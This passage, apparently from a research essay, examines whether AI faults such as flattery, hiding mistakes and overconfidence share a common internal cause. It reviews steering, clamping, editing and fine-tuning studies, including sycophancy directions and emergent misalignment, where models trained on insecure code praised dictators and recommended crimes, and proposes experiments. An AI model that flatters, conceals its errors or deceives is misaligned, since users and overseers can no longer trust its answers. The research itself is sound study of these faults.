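The team should choose a value of c that keeps each fault near its usual rate, because if clamping eliminates a fault, its correlations disappear too, whatever caused them. The team should also clamp an unrelated direction that has a similarly large effect on the output, to check whether any interference of that size would weaken the correlations.

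Clamping the candidate will probably shrink the correlation without eliminating it, because the candidate is unlikely to match the common cause exactly. For example, the three continuous ratings from earlier have correlations of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the candidate has a correlation of 0.9 with the true common cause, clamping it removes 81% of the cause's variance, and the three correlations fall to 0.16, 0.09 and 0.06. If there were a direct link between flattery and concealment, clamping a perfect candidate would leave those two faults correlated with each other but not with overconfidence. The team should therefore check every pair of behaviours, not only the average correlation.

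Even if the correlation disappears completely, the candidate may be carrying the influence of one fault to another rather than causing both. The team could test for this by clamping the candidate only while the model reads the user's first message. The model has not yet flattered anyone at that point, so the candidate can't be passing on the effect of flattery in the text. If the correlation still disappears, the candidate is much more likely to be a cause of both faults. If it remains, the result is inconclusive, because the model may recompute the candidate as it writes.

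### The main case: agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues started with three separate directions rather than a single candidate. These were for praise, agreement with false claims (sycophantic agreement) and agreement with correct claims (genuine agreement). Their nine datasets covered arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in and what a Spanish word means. They used only questions that the model answered reliably when the user suggested no answer. It had to be correct in at least 40 of 50 attempts and assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best.

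Excessive praise is harder to define because a compliment can be deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 was clearly excessive. They also included phrases that look like praise but aren't, such as "perfectly adequate", so that the direction wouldn't just reflect the wording.

They examined the geometry of the directions in five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and steered three of those models. The table gives the change in the behaviour they steered and in whichever of the other two behaviours changed more, in percentage points averaged over all layers.

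| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
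| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Steering was selective at only some layers. It changed the steered behaviour by at least 3 points, and by at least three times as much as the other behaviours, at 11% of layers for praise in Qwen3-4B, the lowest share, and at 63% for praise in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the highest.

The LLaMA figures allow a rough check of proportionality. Steering for praise changed praise by 38.75 points and neither kind of agreement by more than 7.89 on average. A single cause would therefore have to affect praise at least 4.9 times as strongly as sycophantic agreement. Steering for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 7.09 points, so it should have changed praise by about 35, but praise changed by 0.55 at most. The calculation is crude because it uses raw percentages averaged over layers, but that can't explain such a large discrepancy. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt give an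 extreme example, in which a randomised treatment affects one measure and not another. Such a treatment can't be acting only through a single latent variable behind both.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for each behaviour in turn and found that they could still detect the other two from the activations in later layers. This adds little to the geometric evidence, because removing one direction barely affects another nearly at right angles to it. A more informative check was to remove the directions for two behaviours and steer the third, and steering remained selective.

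The effects were much smaller on harder questions. On 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time without steering. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised this to 52.7%, and steering away from it lowered it to 45.3%. Neither changed genuine agreement by more than 0.2 points. The praise vector changed praise by about 14 points (inferred from the reported selectivity score) and agreement by at most 0.2 points.

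These results needed a steering strength of α = 32, compared with 4 in the main experiment. Taken literally, the paper's formula means that α = 32 adds 32 times the average difference between answers with and without the behaviour. A vector that has to be this strong to produce a change of a few points is probably not the main reason the model's agreement varies on these questions.

In multi-turn conversations, the separation was clear on one measure but not on another. Steering for sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging a false assumption 0.26 turns sooner, while steering for genuine agreement made it stop only 0.02 turns sooner. But the number of times the model reversed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic agreement vector and 0.10 with the genuine agreement vector.

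### What selective steering leaves open

Vennemeyer and colleagues make a good case that no single direction drives all three behaviours, but the behaviours could still have a common cause. Each vector came from examples of one behaviour, so steering along it may be closer to forcing that behaviour than to changing its cause. If the behaviours share a latent cause, forcing one should not change the others. For example, approval-seeking could arise in an early layer and feed separate directions for agreement and praise in later layers. Steering along either later direction would then look as selective as it did in their experiments.

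At least the two kinds of agreement show some sign of sharing an early stage. In the early layers of LLaMA-3.3-70B, a classifier mistook 42% of sycophantic agreements for genuine ones but only 0.2% for disagreement. In late layers, it mistook 7% for genuine agreement. The model seems to represent agreement in general before it distinguishes the two kinds. Steering began to work only around layer 20, after their representations had diverged. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours may share structure their linear methods can't detect.

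The design also can't test screening off, because the examples contained no natural correlation between praise and correctness to remove. A single answer to a single claim can't be both sycophantic and genuine agreement, because the claim is either true or false. Measuring a correlation between the two kinds of agreement would require conversations in which the user makes several claims, some right and some wrong.

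Agreement also could not influence praise through the text the model wrote, because the researchers scored praise by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective. The model had no opportunity to agree with a false claim before flattering the user.

Other researchers had already steered "sycophancy" as a whole, including in work on persona vectors (directions for character traits). Vennemeyer and colleagues object that averaging could produce this result. They cite Nora Belrose's finding that a difference-in-means vector overlaps with every linear representation of the concepts its labels mix together. A vector built from mixed examples will therefore change agreement and praise at once, even if the two are separate. This objection holds against studies that measure only the behaviours used to build the vector, but it doesn't explain why a vector built from one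 behaviour would change others that the researchers left out.

### A candidate from trivia questions

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons (single units within a model's layers) associated with hallucination, in which a model states something plausible but false. They collected correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions from six models and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote its answer. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether an answer was false, using a method that gives most neurons a weight of zero. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each model kept a nonzero weight. In Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 83.6% of the time on trivia, compared with 65.2% for one using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

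Gao and colleagues took the neurons whose activity was associated with false answers and multiplied that activity by factors from 0 to 3. They then measured four behaviours they had not used to choose the neurons: answering questions with false premises, following misleading information in the prompt, giving in to a user's incorrect objections, and complying with harmful requests. All four generally became more common as the factor rose. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

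Averaging over behaviours can't explain this result, because the candidate came from trivia alone. But amplifying the neurons may mainly have made it harder for the model to recall facts, which would make it more likely to accept a false premise, believe a misleading passage and abandon a correct answer. This explains compliance with harmful requests less well, unless the intervention also weakened the model's refusals. Testing recall separately, on questions that put no pressure on the model to comply, would help to distinguish poorer recall from a greater tendency to comply.

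Compliance didn't always rise steadily either, and on false premises and harmful requests some models became less compliant at intermediate factors. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushed the activations outside their normal range. They summarise the effects as average slopes over the four behaviours, about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. We can't tell from these averages whether each behaviour changed in proportion to its loading, or from a comparison of rates whether clamping the neurons would remove the correlations between behaviours.

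A later study found much weaker effects on question answering. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B with stricter labels, counting a question only if the model's ten answers were all right or all wrong. Nine of the model's 348,160 neurons were enough to detect false trivia answers fairly well. Accuracy was 49.6% without intervention, 47.2% with these neurons silenced, and 49.0% with their activity doubled.

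The drop after silencing doesn't rule out that these neurons cause false answers. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, and the model may have refused more often, as the over-compliance explanation would predict. Silencing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the nine neurons. Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant, but their test compared silencing the nine with no intervention, not with silencing random neurons.

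The nine neurons also weren't a unique choice. Over three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. If a team clamps nine neurons and the faults remain correlated, correlated neurons that weren't clamped may still be carrying the common cause. The team should therefore repeat the test with larger groups of correlated neurons before it rejects the candidate.

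### Spillover and ratings

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark, compares five steering methods on nine aspects of safety, including refusal, hallucination and bias, and reports that this "entanglement" is routine. Developers want to avoid these side effects. The side effects don't establish a common cause, because a vector can affect several behaviours through separate mechanisms. But scoring every behaviour after each intervention produces much of the data needed for a proportionality test.

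Sycophancy looks more unified in ratings of chatbots' answers than in steering experiments. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that share an overall construct. A chatbot prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because the prompt may have encouraged each behaviour directly.

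The same study compared conversations about personal questions with conversations about moral ones. Overall sycophancy was somewhat higher in the personal conversations, but agreement and excitement didn't differ, so the increase seems to have come from obsequiousness. If the prompt and the topic both acted only through one latent variable, they should have changed the three factors in the same ratio. The topic's effect was small, though, so slight changes in agreement and excitement may have gone undetected.

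Vennemeyer's group has since proposed a narrower common cause. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open praise and "social sycophancy" as expressions of one tendency to flatter and affirm, differing mainly in how explicit they are. Social sycophancy includes validating the user and accepting the user's framing of a problem. A team could extract a candidate from praise alone, steer it, and check whether validation and acceptance of framing change in proportion to their loadings. The team could then clamp the candidate in ordinary conversations and see whether the three behaviours still occur together.

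## Changing one behaviour and watching the others

Changing a candidate common cause shows whether it drives several behaviours. To test whether the behaviours also influence one another, as the network account holds, researchers have to change just one of them and watch the others.

It is hard to change flattery without also changing any common cause. The processes that lead to flattery and concealment may begin in the same place inside the model and separate only later, so the team should intervene as close to the flattering words as it can.

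### Where to intervene

The intervention closest to the behaviour is a change to the text itself. The team tosses a coin before each conversation to decide whether the model's answer will open with "This is a brilliant plan" or a neutral sentence of the same length, then lets the model continue. Nothing inside the model has changed before that sentence, so any common cause starts out the same, on average, in both groups. If concealment is more common after the praise, the praise caused the increase.

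However, the model processes the forced flattering sentence as part of its own answer, which may make it more inclined to please the user in general and so affect both concealment and overconfidence. Forcing the text can therefore show that flattery influences concealment, but not whether it does so directly or by raising a shared variable.

A sentence written by an experimenter may also be unlike anything the model would write. To avoid this, the team can let the model write its own answer and remove the praise direction in the last few layers. This leaves the earlier layers' computation for the current word unchanged, so it can miss a real link. If a precursor of flattery in layer 15 strengthens a precursor of concealment in layer 25, removing the praise direction in layer 45 doesn't stop this. A null result from a late ablation is therefore evidence only against links that run through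 the text or the last few layers.

Another option is a localized weight edit. Researchers developed most of these methods to edit facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes the usual method, which treats one weight matrix W as a memory. W maps a key vector k, which represents a subject such as Lionel Messi, to a vector v = Wk, which carries the fact that he plays for Barcelona. The edit adds an update Δ so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v*, where v* makes the model answer "Inter Miami" instead.

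Flattery has no single subject that could serve as the key, so a team would probably do better with the localized fine-tuning used in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). This method trains only the weights in a chosen set of components, and it rewards the model for giving the new answer while keeping its other facts and its general ability to predict text. A team studying faults should not also reward the model for keeping its levels of concealment or overconfidence unchanged, because that would train away the effect the team wants to measure.

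*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a more precise method, which replaces selected weights in the original model with those from a fine-tuned copy, but only while the model processes selected words. A team could fine-tune a copy to open its answers plainly, then use the copy's late-layer weights for the opening sentence and the original weights for the rest of the answer.

The team can also block one path between two features while leaving both behaviours free to vary. Guo and colleagues used this method, called path patching, to trace how models recall facts. It corrupts the signal from one component to another without changing the sender's other effects. Suppose the team suspects that a flattery feature in layer 15 feeds a concealment feature in layer 25. It runs the model on a conversation with flattery, but computes the concealment feature using the flattery feature's value from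 a conversation without flattery. If flattery stays as common as before but correlates less with concealment, the path was producing part of the correlation. If the correlation doesn't change, the flattery feature may still influence concealment by another route, such as through the text.

### Checking that the edit was local

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) scores edits to facts in three ways that a team could adapt to behaviours. The rewrite score is the increase in the probability of the wanted output, divided by the largest possible increase. If an edit raises the share of plain openings from 80% to 98%, the score is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. The paraphrase score repeats the calculation on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures how much the edit changes similar cases that it should not affect, from 1 for no change to 0 for the largest possible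 change. If an edit meant to reduce flattery also lowers the rate of deserved praise from 60% to 48%, the score is 1 − 0.12/0.60 = 0.8.

Concealment and overconfidence can't be neighbours in this sense, since the experiment tests whether they change, so the team also needs to look inside the model. Guo and colleagues edited three open models to change which sport they associated with certain athletes, then trained classifiers on each layer's activations to see which sport the edited models still represented. When they chose which components to edit by tracing which ones most affected the output, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly, and retraining the models on half of the forgotten facts brought back as much as 63% of the other half. When they instead edited the layers that look up the fact, retraining brought back only about 20%.

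The shallow edit is better for this test because it changes what the model writes and leaves the earlier stages intact, though the deeper edit is better for removing knowledge. A team could confirm that the earlier stages are intact by checking that the candidate common cause has the same value in the original and edited models just before they start their answers.

Suppose the edited model hides mistakes in 35% of conversations, compared with 50% for the original. As another check, the team can start both models' answers with the same plain sentence and measure concealment again. If the gap disappears, the edit reduced concealment by changing the opening. If the gap remains, either the edit reached a common cause or the internal precursor of flattery influences concealment before any praise appears.

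### A successful edit does not reveal where a behaviour is stored

Even if researchers locate flattery in a particular component and successfully edit that component, research on editing facts gives little support for concluding that the edit affected flattery alone.

Hase and colleagues studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that early editing methods used to choose which layer to edit. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "the Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one of their examples, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations at one place in the network at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. The places where much of it returns supposedly store the fact.

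*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is largest. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

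Hase and colleagues then tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance, even when the edit closely resembled the tracing procedure. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up over many others, so it may succeed even at a layer that normally contributes little to recalling the fact.

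Later studies mostly agree with Hase. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing the same layer for every fact works almost as well as editing the best layer for each. On a set of biographical facts, edits at the fixed layer succeeded at a rate of 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 at layers chosen by causal tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the location of the Eiffel Tower at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Park and Jo found better agreement between tracing and editing in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, but they still chose their layers by trying out edits. Guo and colleagues object that Hase's conclusion is too broad, because finding the stage that looks up a fact made their edits more robust.

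In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. With simple steering vectors, steering the 16 heads that best predicted truthfulness worked much better than steering random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well, and both matched fine-tuning the whole model. When they edited single heads, five of 24 randomly chosen ones were each enough on their own.

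So a successful edit is poor evidence that only flattery depends on the edited component. Trained edits carry an extra risk, because training can reduce flattery by any route, including through a common cause. The team should therefore judge how local an edit was from its measured effects.

### Steering many behaviours in turn

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at a time, at strengths that don't degrade the text, and measures how each of 67 behaviours changes as the strength increases. The resulting slopes form a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

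The two accounts predict different tables. If each vector changes only its own behaviour and there are no links, every entry is zero except each behaviour's effect on itself. If every vector works by shifting one common cause, the entry in row i and column j is sᵢλⱼ, where sᵢ is vector i's effect on the cause and λⱼ is behaviour j's loading on it, so all the rows are proportional to one another. In a network, the entries are total effects, which include effects passed on through other behaviours. If a unit of flattery adds 0.5 units of concealment and a unit of concealment adds 0.4 units of overconfidence, steering flattery up by one unit raises overconfidence by 0.2 units, but steering overconfidence need not change flattery. A single common cause can't produce this one-way effect, because a vector that changed overconfidence by shifting the cause would change flattery too.

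The side effects in *SteeringSafety* show how hard such a table can be to interpret. Suppressing refusal consistently made sycophancy worse and also increased the tendency to keep users engaged, whereas steering against hallucination usually had few side effects. Perhaps refusing less causes models to flatter more, or perhaps the refusal vector weakened their resistance to the user in general. By contrast, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise stayed separate, both at their main steering strength and at half of it.

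### A network of symptoms in twelve models

Psychologists have mostly had to run such experiments in simulation. In *Modeling vulnerability and intervention targets in the Borderline Personality Disorder system*, Jiménez, Arango de Montis and Garza-Villarreal (2023) estimated an Ising model of 70 symptoms from 683 patients. They made one symptom at a time more or less likely and counted how many symptoms were then active in 5,000 simulated patients. Difficulty in controlling anger was a promising target for treatment. The simulation can't test the network account because it assumes the links between symptoms, but it does illustrate a prediction called hysteresis. When outside stress rose and then fell, the most strongly connected networks didn't return to their earlier state by the same path.

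*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) looked for spread and persistence of this kind in twelve open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. Borsboom is a co-author, and the study is the most direct application of his network theory to language models. It does not claim that the models suffer or experience anything.

The nodes are twelve internal features in six opposed pairs, with a symptom of depression on one side and a symptom of mania on the other:

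| Depression | Mania |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Negativity bias | Positivity bias |
| Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
| Self-harm | Hostility |

To find the features, Lee and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder in which twelve features had to indicate which symptoms a sentence expressed. Language models had written and labelled the sentences. Steering a feature more strongly raised its measured activation and changed the generated text in the expected way.

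They then gave each model the same 30 questions at each of 50 steps, with five questions for each pair of symptoms, such as "Are you generally sad and depressed?" and "How would you characterize your energy level?" They told the model that it was an AI agent capable of subjective experience and asked it to answer in one sentence. For each question, the model received the other 29 questions with its answers from the previous step, in random order. The text of these answers was the only thing carried over from one step to the next. The model never received its previous answer to the same question, so it couldn't keep a symptom going by copying that answer.

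In steps 1 to 25, they steered one feature on only four of the 30 questions. For depressed mood, these were the questions about depression, affect, energy and motivation. Three preliminary steps, using only those four questions, made the symptom strong at the start. They did not steer in steps 26 to 50.

Steering one symptom gradually activated others, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. Depression symptoms mainly activated each other, as did mania symptoms. The spread and persistence were stronger in larger models.

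Lee and colleagues also estimated a causal graph from the 25 steered steps, using ten trials for each of the twelve features. Their algorithm tests whether one feature's activation helps to predict another's at the next step after controlling for the rest. They repeated this on 1,000 resampled datasets and kept the links that appeared in at least 70% of them. For Qwen3-32B, the model they report in most detail, the links within depression and within mania were dense and mostly positive, and they formed cycles. Links between the two groups were much sparser and generally had small or negative effects.

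Two simulations tested whether the features affected the model's decisions as well as its self-descriptions. In one, a second model asked the steered model for help with a personal problem. In the other, the two models played a game in which they could invest coconuts or raid each other's supply. Steering towards negativity bias made the model less helpful and cooperative, and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant.

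In the resistance test, Lee and colleagues examined whether several active symptoms are harder to correct than one. For the joint condition, they took the questions and answers from steps 25 and 50, when the symptoms had spread. For the single condition, they steered one feature on all 30 questions for one step, which activated that symptom and suppressed the others. Total activation was comparable in the two conditions. They then tried to make the models respond normally by giving a plain order, offering rewards and punishments, or asking them to act like a neutral AI agent. Activation fell less in the joint condition. Larger models followed these instructions better overall, but the extra resistance in the joint condition grew with model size.

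### A shared state would produce the same results

The experiment does show that the models' earlier answers influence their later ones. Steering acted on only four answers, but the other answers also changed, and the four could affect the others only through the text. But the influence could pass through many separate links, such as one from guilt to low self-esteem, or through a single internal variable that depends on the previous answers and drives all the new ones.

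Suppose the model computes one number, θ, for how depressed the previous answers sound. θ is the average of the six depression features at the previous step, and each feature equals θ unless steering sets it to 1. All the features start at 0. If the team steers guilt, θ rises to 0.17 at step 2, 0.52 at step 5 and 0.99 at step 25. When the steering then stops, all six features stay at 0.99 because the previous answers still sound depressed. Steering one symptom has therefore raised the others, and the change has persisted, without any link between particular symptoms.

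We can also write this model without θ:

xᵢ(t) = (1/6) Σⱼ xⱼ(t − 1)

In this form, it is a network in which every feature influences every other with a strength of 1/6. If some random variation were added, the algorithm Lee's team used would probably find a dense graph full of cycles. The algorithm assumes that the features have no hidden common cause, so it rules out that explanation from the start. Lee and colleagues concede that this assumption is strong and often hard to justify.

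The algorithm also assumes that steering a feature directly affects only that feature. The single condition of the resistance test gives this some support, since steering in that condition did suppress the other symptoms. But the sentences that defined the features could carry several labels at once. For example, "I am worthless and everything is my fault" might activate both low self-esteem and guilt. Some of the apparent spread between symptoms could come from this overlap.

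A shared state could also explain the resistance result. In the joint condition, the model receives 29 answers that together describe someone sad, guilty, pessimistic and afraid of risk. In the single condition, it receives 29 answers that all express one symptom, whatever the question was about. The joint answers probably describe a depressed person more convincingly, so they could produce a stronger shared state that one instruction at the end doesn't override.

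### The replies to other explanations

Lee and colleagues discuss the idea that the models were simply playing a persona. They reply that "persona" is a loose term for any behaviour that resembles a character, and that it is hard to turn into a claim that evidence could refute. This is true of much talk about personas, but a more specific version of the idea can be tested. The "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o is a single number that researchers can measure and change. A depressed persona could be a similar feature, and the instruction to write as an agent with subjective experience may well have encouraged such a persona.

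They also consider semantic coherence, a model's tendency to keep its output consistent with the text before it. They argue that if coherence explained the resistance, answers that all express one symptom should be the hardest to correct, because they are the most coherent. They found this in most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, but the opposite in larger ones. The argument depends on one repeated symptom being more coherent than a mixture. The sentences may be more similar, but expressing guilt in reply to a question about energy levels isn't obviously more coherent than expressing tiredness. Larger models may simply be better at recognising that different symptoms belong to the same kind of person.

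Lee and colleagues answer that their account is compatible with the objection that language models only match patterns in their training data, because it describes the mechanism behind those patterns. They acknowledge that they did not cleanly rule out every alternative, and argue only that their interpretation is coherent and competitive.

### The condition that would decide

The study never held a candidate common cause fixed. A follow-up could use the same 30 questions and steer guilt in the same way, while clamping a candidate for the shared depressed state on the other 26 questions. The clamp would hold the candidate at its average from unsteered runs. The team should extract the candidate from unrelated material, such as stories with despondent and contented narrators, so that its definition doesn't depend on the twelve features.

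In the example with θ, clamping it at 0 keeps the other five depression features at 0 for the first 25 steps, although guilt is still at 1. If the team then removes both the steering and the clamp, all six features settle at 0.17 instead of 0.99. If the influence runs through separate links that don't involve the candidate, the clamp makes no difference, and all six features reach 0.99 as before.

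As with any clamp, the team needs a comparison run that clamps an unrelated direction. The team should also have a separate judge score the symptoms from the text, rather than rely on the twelve features. If the candidate's direction overlaps with the features' directions, clamping it will lower the feature readings even when the answers are just as gloomy.

A clamp that stops guilt from spreading to low self-esteem might only be blocking the link between those two symptoms, so the team should repeat the experiment starting from each of the other depression symptoms. If the same clamp stops the spread between every pair of symptoms, the candidate is acting as a shared cause. If it stops the spread between only some pairs, the results better fit a network, or a mixture of a network and a shared cause. If it stops none, the team has ruled out that candidate, but another may be the shared cause.

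The measured activations that Lee and colleagues released can be used to check for a common cause without a new experiment. If a single state drives all the depression symptoms, the unsteered symptoms should rise in the same ratios whichever symptom the experimenters steered. If the links are separate, steering guilt should raise the symptoms closest to it more than the others, and steering risk-aversion should produce a different pattern. The first few steps would be the most informative, because many symptoms may be near their ceiling by step 25.

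## Training copies on one behaviour

Training a model on one behaviour often changes others as well. Suppose a team trains a copy of a model on several thousand flattering answers, and the copy then hides its mistakes in 30% of test conversations, up from 2%. The training may have raised a variable behind both behaviours, such as approval-seeking, or flattery may promote concealment directly, so the team can't tell from this result alone which explanation is right.

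One way flattery could directly cause concealment is through the text of the test answer. As with a localized edit, the team can block this route by starting every answer with the same plain sentence, or by testing concealment on tasks that give no occasion for flattery. If the copy still hides more mistakes than it did before training, any direct link between the two behaviours must have formed during training.

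### Four groups of copies

To separate the two explanations, the team needs two sets of training data and two ways of training. Half of the copies learn from flattering answers, and the other half from neutral answers to the same questions, of the same length and format. In each half, the team trains some copies normally and others with the candidate common cause clamped. At every word of the training text, the clamp sets the candidate to the value that the original model computes for that text. Training can then change the model only in ways that don't depend on moving the candidate. The team removes the clamp before the test so that conditions are the same for all copies.

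Suppose the four groups hide mistakes at these rates:

| Training data | Candidate free | Candidate clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers | 2% | 2% |
| Flattering answers | 30% | 4% |

Flattery training raises concealment by 28 points when the candidate is free to change, but by only 2 points when it is held fixed. So 26 of the 28 points, or 93% of the rise, depend on the candidate changing. Statisticians call this kind of calculation mediation analysis.

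The calculation needs the neutral copies trained with the clamp, even though leaving them out would save money. If clamped training alone had raised concealment to 4%, flattery training would have added nothing under the clamp, and the share would be 100%.

The share of the rise that runs through the candidate also depends on the scale. Flattery training multiplies the odds of concealment by 21 without the clamp and by about 2 with it, so on the log-odds scale the share is only 77%. The team should choose the scale before it sees the results.

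With 1,000 test conversations in each group, the remaining rise of 2 points has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points, which puts the share between roughly 87% and 98%. This interval does not account for differences between training runs, which can be large. The team should train several copies in each group and use the copy, rather than the conversation, as the unit of analysis.

A high share does not prove a common cause, because the candidate may only pass on flattery's effect on concealment. As before, the team can check by raising the candidate in the original model and seeing whether flattery increases. If the candidate drives flattery, copies should also learn to flatter more slowly when the clamp stops them from using it, so learning speed is another clue.

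### Emergent misalignment

The closest experiments to this design concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts misbehaving in unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned copy praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the copy gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. None of the eight questions called for code, so insecure code in the answers can't explain the 20% rate.

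Betley and colleagues also trained a copy on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This counts against a direct link from writing insecure code to misalignment, since both copies learned to write it. A variable for the kind of person who would give such an answer seems to explain the result better. However, Nadaf didn't find this contrast in the behaviour of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

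OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. Copies of GPT-4o trained on either kind of incorrect answer became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. The copies trained on incorrect answers and those trained on correct answers correspond to the two groups in which the candidate cause is left free to change.

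Training on insecure code has a less reliable effect in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and compared how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three more models showed the effect in only one run. The original finding did replicate in GPT-4o, where insecure code raised deception by 23.1 percentage points.

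The choice of neutral data also matters. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. Neither dataset contained anything malicious, yet 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned, close to the 4.01% found earlier for malicious code. A team that used such data for its neutral copies could wrongly conclude that training on bad behaviour had no special effect. Good answers to the same questions are a safer choice.

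### One shared direction or several

If a single variable drives emergent misalignment, training should shift that variable in every separately trained copy. Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a variable by computing each copy's difference-in-means vector between misaligned and aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that copies trained on different datasets gave very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Soligo's team also used a direction from one copy to suppress misalignment in another.

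Chen and colleagues (2025) instead derived their candidates, called persona vectors, from the original model. They compared its activations when prompted to be evil with those when prompted to be kind. This method avoids defining the candidate by the misalignment it is supposed to explain. They found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along such vectors.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the copies also use the same components. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Random top fives would have about 0.001 heads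 in common on average.

They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads from the same layers left the rates at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The shared heads are also consistent with Thomson's sampling theory, which involves many small, overlapping processes.

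Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical direction had a similarity of −0.04 with the one from insecure code. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the medical advice as computer functions produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 with the original medical direction.

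They also tried to repair the medical copy of Olmo by ablation. Removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. This is hard to explain if a single variable causes the misalignment in both copies. However, the increase might reflect general damage to the model's safety training. Removing a random direction of similar importance would help test this.

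They also tested how far misalignment spreads by measuring the distance between each test question and the training data in the original model's activations. The trained copy's answers tended to be less misaligned on questions further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This result rules out a variable that training raises equally in every conversation, but not one that training raises mainly in conversations similar to the training data.

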